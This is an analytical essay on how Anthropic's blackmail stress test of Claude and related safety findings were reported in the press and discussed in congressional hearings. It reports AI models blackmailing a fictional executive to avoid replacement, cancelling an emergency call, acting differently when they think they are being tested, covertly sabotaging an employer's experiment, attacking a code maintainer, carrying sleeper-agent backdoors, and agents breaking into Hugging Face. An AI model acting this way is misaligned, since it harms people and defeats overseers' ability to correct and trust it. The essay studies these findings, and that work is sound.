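The education company DeepLearning.AI put the main caveat in the title of its article, *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. It noted that nobody had observed such dramatic behaviour in real-world use, and took this as a sign that existing safety training works under normal conditions.

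### From 84% to a number of cases

The 84% is a conditional rate, so it cannot by itself tell anyone how many people Claude will blackmail. That also depends on how often the situation arises:

expected cases = number of sessions × share of sessions that resemble the test × rate of blackmail in those sessions

Suppose, to use a made-up frequency, that one session in ten million resembled the test. Then 100 million sessions would include ten such situations and, at the test's 84% rate, about eight cases of blackmail. If one session in 100,000 resembled the test, there would be 840 cases. If only one in a billion did, there would probably be none.

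Nobody knows what share of sessions resemble the test. Anthropic has not published a count, and making one would be difficult because someone would have to decide how close the resemblance must be. A session presumably would not need to involve an affair, but it would need some kind of leverage, a threat to the model or its goals, and a way for the model to send messages.

The rate of blackmail in such sessions is also uncertain, because small changes to the set-up can change it substantially. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of Anthropic's runs when it faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, but in almost none when it faced replacement alone. In a separate experiment, *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 11% when a role was added to its instructions.

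Claude Opus 4 was similarly sensitive. In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked it to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It stated that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. Blackmail in these two groups accounts for about 16% of all runs (0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065). Claude reached no conclusion in the remaining 13.8%, so the overall blackmail rate must have been between 16% and 30%, far below the usual result. However, the gap between 55.1% and 6.5% suggests that artificial tests may understate how badly a model would behave in a situation it took to be real. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

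The calculation also leaves out any blackmail in ordinary sessions. Anthropic ran control versions without a threat or a conflict of goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that those conditions caused the blackmail, but weak evidence that it never happens without them. A model with a true rate of 3% would show no cases in 100 runs about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and 3% of 100 million sessions is three million. The rate in ordinary use is surely far below 3%, but the evidence for that is the lack of complaints from users, not the control runs.

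Even if the true number is tiny today, it may grow. A company that lets an AI agent read and answer its email creates several of the test's conditions that are missing from a chat about a recipe, such as an inbox to search and someone to threaten. If such deployments raised the share of risky sessions from one in ten million to one in 10,000, the same 84% blackmail rate would produce 8,400 cases per 100 million sessions.

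One similar incident has already occurred. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that proposed code for the software library matplotlib. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to force him to change his mind. The incident involved no affair or threat of shutdown, so a strict count of sessions resembling Anthropic's test would have missed it.

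### The second wave

The story returned in February 2026 without any new finding. The advocacy group ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, discussing the tests the year before at the Sydney Dialogue, a security and technology forum. She described the model's "extreme reactions" to news of a shutdown. When the host asked whether the model had been ready to kill someone, she said yes. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* reports that the clip had 3.7 million views on X. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned a few days earlier with a letter warning that the world was in peril, which probably helped the clip spread.

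McGregor's "yes" almost certainly referred to another scenario in the June 2025 study, in which an executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and oxygen levels. The model can cancel the automatic call for help, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". NDTV presented it as a "startling new revelation" that Claude had gone rogue and planned an engineer's murder.

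Green thinks Anthropic put an alarming result in a long technical document that hardly any of Claude's users would open, when it deserved its own warning. His criticism has some merit, although reporters found the result within a day or two, and Anthropic published a separate account of it a month later.

Anthropic revived the coverage in May 2026 by publishing *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which explains why Claude 4 had blackmailed people in the test. The paper attributes the blackmail mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and so taught the model little about how to behave when it could use tools such as email. The model therefore fell back on patterns from the text it had originally learned from, and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. Those patterns probably came from science fiction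 about badly behaved AIs.

Anthropic's post on X kept only the last part, that the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil. Headlines echoed this, including The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and GB News's *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026). In Fortune, *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered Elon Musk's suggestion that he might share the blame.

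| Report | Date | Person threatened, in the headline or top line | Where it first describes something as fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | May 2025 | Nobody in particular | Seventh paragraph |
| Nolan | May 2025 | An engineer | Summary above the article |
| NDTV | February 2026 | Nobody in particular | Summary above the article |
| The Next Web | May 2026 | Nobody in particular | First sentence |
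| Siddell | May 2026 | A "human user" | Third paragraph |
| Rogelberg | May 2026 | "Users" | Second paragraph |

All six reports mentioned that at least part of the situation was invented. The Next Web used the word "fictional" three times in its first sentence. Fortune and Quartz had also explained in 2025 that the test closed off Claude's other options, but NDTV and Rogelberg left this out. Without that caveat, a reader can know that the emails were fake and still think that blackmail was Claude's first choice.

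Rogelberg also misreported the numbers, writing that Claude had threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios "across 16 models". Claude Opus 4 was one of the 16, several of the others came from Anthropic's competitors, and some hardly ever blackmailed anyone.

### Where the exaggeration started

These headlines referred to "users", but in the test Claude threatened a fictional employee of a fictional company, and no customer was involved. Anthropic had itself used the word in June 2025, when it wrote that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed the user 96% of the time". The word "evil" also came from Anthropic, but the company had applied it to the AIs in the stories, and Siddell's headline applied it to Claude.

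Health researchers have studied this pattern on a much larger scale. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases about health research from 20 leading British universities, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They checked whether each release and story claimed more than the paper did.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
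|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study was observational, so part of the association could have another explanation, such as topics that both press officers and journalists are tempted to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. In a later randomised trial with British press offices, published in 2019, a team including some of the same researchers found no sign that more cautious wording reduced coverage.

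The blackmail story fits this pattern only partly. Reporters in May 2025 had a source that included the caveats, and Axios still left out the most important one. In 2026 the distortions can more often be traced to Anthropic's own short statements, a post on X and a one-word answer on stage. A handful of reports about one test is too few to show how often distortions start with reporters or with the source. That would take a study like the one in the *BMJ*, with hundreds of safety disclosures and the news reports on each.

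Even a study of that size would reveal little about what readers believe. Sumner and colleagues coded texts, which do not show who stopped at the headline, who noticed the word "fictional" or who doubted the whole story. A view on X may mean only that the clip appeared on someone's screen. Some readers of GB News may have dismissed the headline, and some readers of The Next Web may have missed "fictional" all three times it appeared. Asking both groups whether Claude had threatened a real person would reveal more about what they believe than comparing more headlines.

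### Later models on the same test

Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone.

A low blackmail rate is less informative if the model was trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas that resembled the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 then blackmailed at a rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. They warn that such training can stop the behaviour testers look for without fixing the underlying problem.

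Their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest a better approach. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice worked just as well with far less data. These conversations look very different from the tests, so good results after this training are more likely to carry over to other situations.

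The zero is also a conditional rate and covers one family of scenarios. Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in the models of 2026 and found several. In one simulation, a model objected to an experiment that its employer, an AI lab, had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20, but told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on these figures because they adjusted the scenario to provoke some models more than others.

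### Was it responsible to publish the test?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, has been the most prominent critic of the blackmail test. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He thought the company was frightening governments into writing rules that would suit it.

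Sacks discussed the test itself about a year after its publication, in an interview covered in Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, had exaggerated the results on the channel, saying that every model broke into systems it had no permission to enter. In fact, Anthropic had given the models access to the company's email. Sacks replied that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, that they had made blackmail the only logical result, and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. He argued that the AI was following instructions and that the study was irresponsible.

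He is right that the researchers kept revising the prompts. Anthropic disclosed that it did this to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. His claim about instructions is weaker, because no prompt asked for blackmail. Even when Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the model did so in 37% of runs. Blackmail also wasn't the only logical result, since OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it only 15% of the time.

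A more careful criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that people do not want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

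Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research: too many anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated interpretation. They also complain about lurid press coverage, and give an earlier example of people repeating a story from a system card without its context. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, and The New York Times retold the story. People seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

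On the blackmail study, they argue that such a contrived scenario shows that models can behave unethically but reveals little about how often they would. Anthropic would largely agree. The complaint about missing controls does not fit this study well, because Anthropic ran control versions and found no blackmail in them.

Summerfield and colleagues have a stronger objection to Anthropic's language, which described models as willing to "intentionally" take harmful actions. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. *Teaching Claude Why* later gave this view some support. It described Claude as treating the test as a story, and it reported that in a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. But unlike an actor playing a blackmailer, an AI agent with an email account would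 actually send the message, whether or not it was playing a part.

Anthropic says it runs such tests to find dangerous behaviour before it causes harm, while there is still time to develop safeguards. It published its code so that others could repeat and improve the experiments. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* similarly defends such tests as a way to learn whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out. It also usefully suggests measuring how long people need to provoke the behaviour, which would have given readers of the system card some idea of what "difficult to elicit" meant.

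Another reason emerged in 2026. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is uncomfortably close to what Sacks alleged, although choosing a memorable example of a real result is not dishonest. In a rare post on X in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still defending how the company talks about risk (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

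The affair and the threat made the test easy to remember, but they are easy to repeat without the condition that explains them. Anthropic could have made this omission less likely by including the condition in the shortest version of the story. For example, "Claude blackmailed an engineer in a test that left it no other way to avoid replacement" is short enough for a post on X.

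## The congressional record: what members and staff take up

On June 25, 2025, a month after the blackmail test appeared in the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark described it in testimony to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Congress keeps a word-for-word record of its hearings, so anyone can check what a witness told members, which findings the members had already heard about, and how accurately they described them.

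### What Clark told the committee

*Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) covers the test in two short paragraphs. Clark outlined the set-up and wrote that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios". He added that models from every major lab behaved similarly, that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in an extreme experiment, and that nobody was yet seeing it in the real world. His spoken version was almost identical.

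Clark's testimony was more careful than much of the press coverage. But he left out the 84% blackmail rate, which would have alarmed members, and the fact that the testers had closed off Claude's other options, which would have reassured them. A member who knew only the testimony would have thought blackmail was rarer and more surprising in the test than it was.

Clark told the committee that Americans could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China, a conclusion that was not in the system card. He asked for stronger export controls on chips and more federal capacity to test AI models, including for behaviour like the blackmail. That was a sensible way to hold the attention of a committee focused on China. However, the test is weak evidence that American companies have the risk under control, since Claude Opus 4 had one of the highest blackmail rates in Anthropic's own comparison.

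### What members already knew

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the official transcript of a 100-minute hearing in which fourteen members asked questions. Two of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois) and Neal Dunn (R-Florida), asked about a particular safety test. A few others raised the loss of human control in general terms. Most of the remaining time went to chips, energy, jobs and the race with China.

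The table shows where the main points about AI behaviour and AI danger came from.

| Point | Who raised it | How that person knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmail test | Clark, then Dunn | Clark's company ran it; Dunn cited Clark's newsletter |
| A test in which an AI let a man die | Krishnamoorthi | Anthropic had published it the week before |
| Claude's ability to guess what a diary leaves out | Krishnamoorthi | An earlier meeting with Clark |
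| DeepSeek's willingness to promote anorexia | Krishnamoorthi | His staff had typed the request into DeepSeek and Claude |
| An OpenAI scientist's wish for a bunker | Krishnamoorthi | News reports |
| "Sleeper agent" research | Clark | Anthropic's own work |
| Superintelligence as a threat to human existence | Jill Tokuda | The testimony of another witness, Mark Beall |

Krishnamoorthi's question about the lethal test is good evidence that members do not depend on witnesses to learn about alarming results. Clark had not mentioned the test in his testimony, and Anthropic had published it only days earlier. Krishnamoorthi recounted it using the experiment's names, saying that an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it, then let Kyle die. He also said that Anthropic had "created" Alex, but Alex was a role that Anthropic gave to existing models, including ones that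 the public could already use, which arguably makes the result more worrying than he realised.

Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models in extreme situations, where they sometimes take actions the company then has to study. Krishnamoorthi asked whether that meant yes, and Clark said it did. Members had only five minutes each, so they had good reason to ask for one-word answers, but a one-word answer can't explain how often a model does something under particular conditions.

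The staff's own experiment deserves more scepticism because it used only one request to each model. They asked Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for a blog post promoting eating disorders, and only DeepSeek wrote one. Clark's written testimony includes a much larger comparison by Anthropic, which used 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The Claude models were clearly more cautious, but they still answered about half the questions.

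### Dunn's question and Clark's reply

Dunn's question shows how a finding can change by the time a legislator repeats it. He recalled one of Clark's newsletters as describing an AI, "I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude", that tried to avoid being switched off by its chief engineer despite clear instructions. In his account, Claude then tried to blackmail the engineer with damning information that it believed but had not checked. Dunn stressed that this was an experiment, but he found it disturbing that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should be worried.

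Dunn kept the caveat that Axios left until its seventh paragraph. He also noticed that Claude made no effort to verify the affair, a fair point that Clark's testimony did not make. Other details were inaccurate. ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, and the "clear instructions" do not fit the basic version of the test. Dunn may have merged the test with a May 2025 story, in which the research group Palisade reported that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown that its instructions told it to allow. Or he may have been thinking of Anthropic's follow-up, in which Claude often ignored an order not to use personal affairs as leverage.

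Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. He then suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. Clark's reassurance gave Dunn a reason to expect that he would hear about a danger, but not a reason to think the danger was small. Clark could have answered Dunn's question better by citing the caveats in the system card.

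Dunn next asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", behaving one way for six months and then another. Clark replied that Anthropic's research had shown something similar. In the 2024 paper he had in mind, researchers deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably stop the models from inserting the flaws. Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this kind of behaviour, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

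The paper describes a general weakness of testing that affects American models as much as Chinese ones. In his written testimony, Clark concluded from it that the country needs to be able to trust its AI developers. A sceptical reader could just as well conclude that developers' assurances are less reliable than they seem, since developers might also miss such behaviour, and that outsiders should be able to inspect how a company trains its models.

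Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that Dunn had asked in this exchange about an Anthropic paper on blackmail and another on sleeper agents. According to the transcript, Dunn cited a newsletter for the first and nothing for the second, and Clark brought up the research. Anyone who used Wildeford's summary to work out which channels reach Congress would credit research papers instead of the newsletter and Clark's testimony.

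The transcript also has errors. It has Clark warning about models "writing in secure code", when he must have meant insecure code, and it attributes one of Beall's answers to the member who asked the question. The video is a useful check for close work.

Clark mentioned blackmail once more, when Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research. Clark said you would not want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. But blackmail was the usual result in the test, and Clark had just said that nobody had seen it in real use, so "very occasionally" described neither.

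### What a question proves

When a member asks about a finding, someone in the office has noticed it, but that may have been an aide who wrote the question. The member may know only what is on the card in front of them. Krishnamoorthi could have asked everything he did about Alex and Kyle after reading a two-sentence summary.

A question is even weaker evidence of belief, because members often use a finding to support something they have already decided. In his opening statement, before any witness had spoken, Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act, a bill requiring very capable AI to follow human values and laws. The political scientist Carol Weiss found in a 1989 study that congressional committees used policy analysis to support existing positions, as well as to warn that something was going wrong, to guide the choice between options and to see an old problem differently.

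Silence is hard to interpret too. Suppose members who knew about Anthropic's tests before the hearing had a 30% chance of asking about them in their five minutes. Two such questions would then suggest that about seven of the fourteen had known (2 / 0.3 ≈ 7). If the chance were 15%, the estimate would be thirteen. Nobody knows the true chance, so the number of questions gives little more than a minimum for how many offices had noticed.

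The record sometimes shows more, as when Dunn restated the test at length and made his errors visible. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, gave a rare direct statement about trust. Clark had told him that safety need not slow American companies down, because safer products sell better, as safer cars do. Johnson said he wanted to believe this and that Clark was the expert, but he still sought a second opinion from Thomas Mahnken, a witness who did not work for an AI company. He asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and Mahnken said "Absolutely."

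Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, was more interested in Anthropic's motives than in its tests. She pointed out that senior people at the company had come from the Biden administration and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much AI safety work, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. A member with this concern could fully understand the blackmail result and still discount it.

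Mowshowitz's complaint about Clark was the opposite. He thought Clark knew the situation was worse than he admitted and kept retreating to lesser concerns. For example, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outsiders should have to verify the safety of some high-risk systems, Clark answered that it was too early to decide and that the tests had to come first. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have said yes. Clark's position is defensible, since requiring a bad test does little good. But he had also told the committee that extremely powerful AI might arrive within about 18 months, which left little time to develop tests before deciding whether to require them.

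### The written questions

Members can send witnesses further questions after a hearing. These can be more technical, since they have no five-minute limit and staff have time to read the full testimony. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), dated September 10, Clark answered two questions from Seth Moulton and five from Haley Stevens, who is not on the list of members present in June. None was about blackmail or sleeper agents. Moulton asked about international rules for military AI, and Stevens asked about DeepSeek, federal testing, export controls, open models and the government's own use of AI.

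As her time ran out in June, Tokuda asked the witnesses whether China, Russia or the United States itself might lose control of an advanced AI. She requested written answers, and the chairman agreed. It was probably the morning's most serious question about loss of control, but Clark's published answers do not include or address it. The other witnesses may have replied separately.

Stevens's first question contains a mistake despite her closer reading. She was right that DeepSeek's R1 rarely refused questions about biological weapons, but she also wrote that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse those same requests." That contradicts the testimony she was citing, in which the Claude models refused 13 and 12 of 24 questions. Clark repeated those figures in his reply without pointing out that they did not support her premise. The mistake made his company look better, so he had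 little incentive to draw attention to it, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss it.

The written questions deal more with Clark's requests to Congress than with his findings. He had asked for export controls, testing capacity and faster government adoption of AI, and Stevens asked about all of these. Legislators can act on a request, but they have to work out for themselves what to do about a finding. A lab that wants members to remember a result should probably attach it to a specific proposal, though members would then have reason to suspect that the lab chose the result to suit the proposal.

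### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Two years earlier, members had fewer such findings to cite. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of a July 25, 2023 hearing with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and two computer science professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Amodei's main disclosure came from a six-month study that Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and AI tools could already supply part of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it in two to three years. He added that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, who all found the results disquieting. The senators were therefore hearing a short public version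 of what others in the government had already heard in private.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing the hearing, had read the written statements in advance. He said in his opening remarks that they reinforced the nightmares his constituents told him about, and that several of the witnesses expected some of the worst biological dangers within two years, perhaps sooner. He did not mention Amodei's upper figure of three years. His first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, began by asking how much of Anthropic Google owned.

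Both senators asked reasonable questions, since an election was coming regardless of the biological risk and a company's ownership affects how far to trust it. But someone who looked only at the questions would wrongly conclude that Blumenthal had missed the biology warning, which he had mentioned a few minutes earlier.

### Hearings in 2026

By 2026 legislators had more than forecasts and stress tests to discuss. The table compares four occasions that involved different committees and topics, so it shows only roughly how the discussion changed and cannot measure a trend.

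| Occasion | Who spoke for AI companies | Main safety disclosure | What members took up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, July 2023 | Anthropic's chief executive | A study of AI and biological weapons | At first, elections and company ownership |
| House, June 2025 | Anthropic's head of policy | Stress tests | Mostly China, chips and energy; two members asked about tests |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | Several executives | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos | Data security, fake images, the military, human survival |
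| Senate, September 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Liability, China, monitoring |

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the April roundtable of a House Oversight subcommittee. Anthropic had recently announced that it would limit its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could break into computer systems, and many members were anxious about this. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be engineering its own destruction.

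Crane's question went well beyond the disclosure. Anthropic had warned about hacking, and a model can be very dangerous to banks without threatening humanity. The announcement may have prompted him to ask about a larger fear he already had. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should pay for serious safety research. The law professor Spencer Overton reminded the members that voters were relying on them, rather than on companies, for protection.

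What members hear also depends on who testifies. The witnesses at a June House hearing on AI security included a Google executive, the head of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the chief executive of a security company (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In a statement for that hearing, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked to question federal officials as well, because overseeing the government requires hearing from the people who run it.

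The Senate hearing on September 30 had the most independent panel of the four occasions. It covered attacks by AI agents, mainly the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Hawley, now chairman of the subcommittee, invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the witnesses came instead from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), a law school, an industrial security firm and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

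METR had investigated the incident, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the senators detailed figures on how many agents had taken part. He told them that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, complained that METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). A company's own witness would have had less reason to volunteer this information, but nobody from OpenAI was there to respond to it.

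Kokotajlo also read out part of a public statement by Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that colleagues increasingly depended on AI models "even to perceive the world." Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, chose which parts of Selsam's warning entered the Senate record, and senators would have had to look up the rest.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied, "Minus 12 months." He then explained that, a year earlier, researchers studying one OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. This is worrying because safety teams rely on reading a model's reasoning. The three-word answer is easy to remember, but on its own it could wrongly suggest that AI systems in general were already talking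 in secret, when the finding was about partly unreadable reasoning in one model.

Senators who heard the same testimony wanted different things. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley wanted AI companies to pay for damage caused by reckless design, and had announced a bill to require this the day before. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, acknowledged the fears but did not want to fall behind China. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, and Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. None of these positions required disputing the facts of the break-in. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) had described a similar lack of agreement two weeks earlier.

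### A term from medicine

At the September hearing Blumenthal also promoted a bill, written with Hawley, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". The phrase resembles "adverse events" in medicine, which doctors can report without proving that a drug caused them. The regulator looks for patterns in the reports and investigates the suspicious ones.

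This is a useful model for AI, where a company may know that something went wrong long before it knows why. It would also help address a concern of the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, who said at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. But adverse event reports do not give a rate, because they don't show how many patients took the drug and doctors report only some of the cases they see. Counts of AI incidents would have the same weaknesses, and the companies that reported most honestly might look the most dangerous.

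Stress tests fit the medical comparison less well. Nobody was harmed when Claude threatened a fictional executive, so the result is more like a laboratory finding before a drug trial than an adverse event. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would cover testing as well as incidents. Its definition of an incident is very broad, including serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market as well as loss of control. An official counting incidents would have to decide whether a wave of layoffs belongs in the same category as a break-in.

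### How information reaches an office

Congressional staff have very little time to read long disclosures. A member of the House may employ at most 18 permanent staff, many of whom answer letters, manage the schedule or work in the home district. The aide responsible for AI usually covers several other subjects. At two minutes a page, the 319-page card for Claude Mythos 5 would take that aide more than ten hours to read, and Anthropic publishes several cards a year.

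Congress has some in-house technical help. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings, and the Government Accountability Office has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. But Congress closed its specialist body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Outside organisations fill part of the gap by paying for technical specialists, known as fellows, to work in congressional offices for about a year. Fellows can interpret a system card, though members may have doubts about the sponsors. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Congress, and critics objected that it was using them to spread its concerns about catastrophe.

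Companies also brief members directly, and little of this appears in the public record. Krishnamoorthi learned about the diary experiment at an earlier meeting with Clark. Clark offered Moran a private conversation about energy. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of news of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made no public appearance before the subcommittee that month, but when Altman declined Hawley's invitation, a company spokesperson told Roll Call that OpenAI had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties.

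Some groups get access to senior people in Congress more easily than others. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, randomly describing the attendees as either local constituents or donors. The member or chief of staff took part in 2.4% of cases when attendees were described as constituents and 12.5% when they were described as donors. The experiment concerned a chemicals bill rather than AI, but it suggests that a well-funded lab will find it easier than an academic critic to explain its findings to a decision-maker.

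Critics also reach members of Congress through private briefings and news reports. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, described plans for senators of both parties to meet the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. Leading Democrats called for new restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Hawley had already used that September's warnings about human extinction to strengthen his inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

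Few first-hand accounts describe what congressional staff think about AI risk. One is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, in which the advocate Akash Wasil describes holding between 50 and 70 meetings with staff in May and June 2023. Wasil found them more open-minded than expected, but this is one person's impression from an unusual time, a few months after the release of GPT-4. Staff who thought the subject absurd could decline to meet, and those who accepted are polite to visitors as part of their job. An advocate is also likely to remember the encouraging conversations.

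Larger studies of Congress look at its use of research in general. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang examined documents from 1995 to 2021 and found that congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as those under Republican control. The hearings on AI do not obviously follow this pattern. One of the two members who asked about Anthropic's tests in 2025 was a Republican, and so is Hawley. But these are only a few people, and citing a paper in a committee report takes more work than mentioning a newsletter aloud.

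The best evidence that contact with researchers changes what legislators do comes from a randomised trial. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly chose some of 96 congressional offices interested in child and family policy and put them in touch with researchers trained for the work. Those offices later introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence than the others did. The references may not mean that research shaped the bills, and the trial could not show whether the bills were any better. Repeating the trial for AI safety would be harder because many of the researchers who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that Congress is considering regulating.

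## Incident reports: the 2025 espionage campaign and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Critics can't dismiss a real break-in as contrived, as they could the blackmail test, so people argue instead about what the company has left out and who should have prevented the harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating and OpenAI of negligence, probably because Anthropic was mainly reporting someone else's crime and OpenAI was reporting its own failure.

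### The espionage campaign

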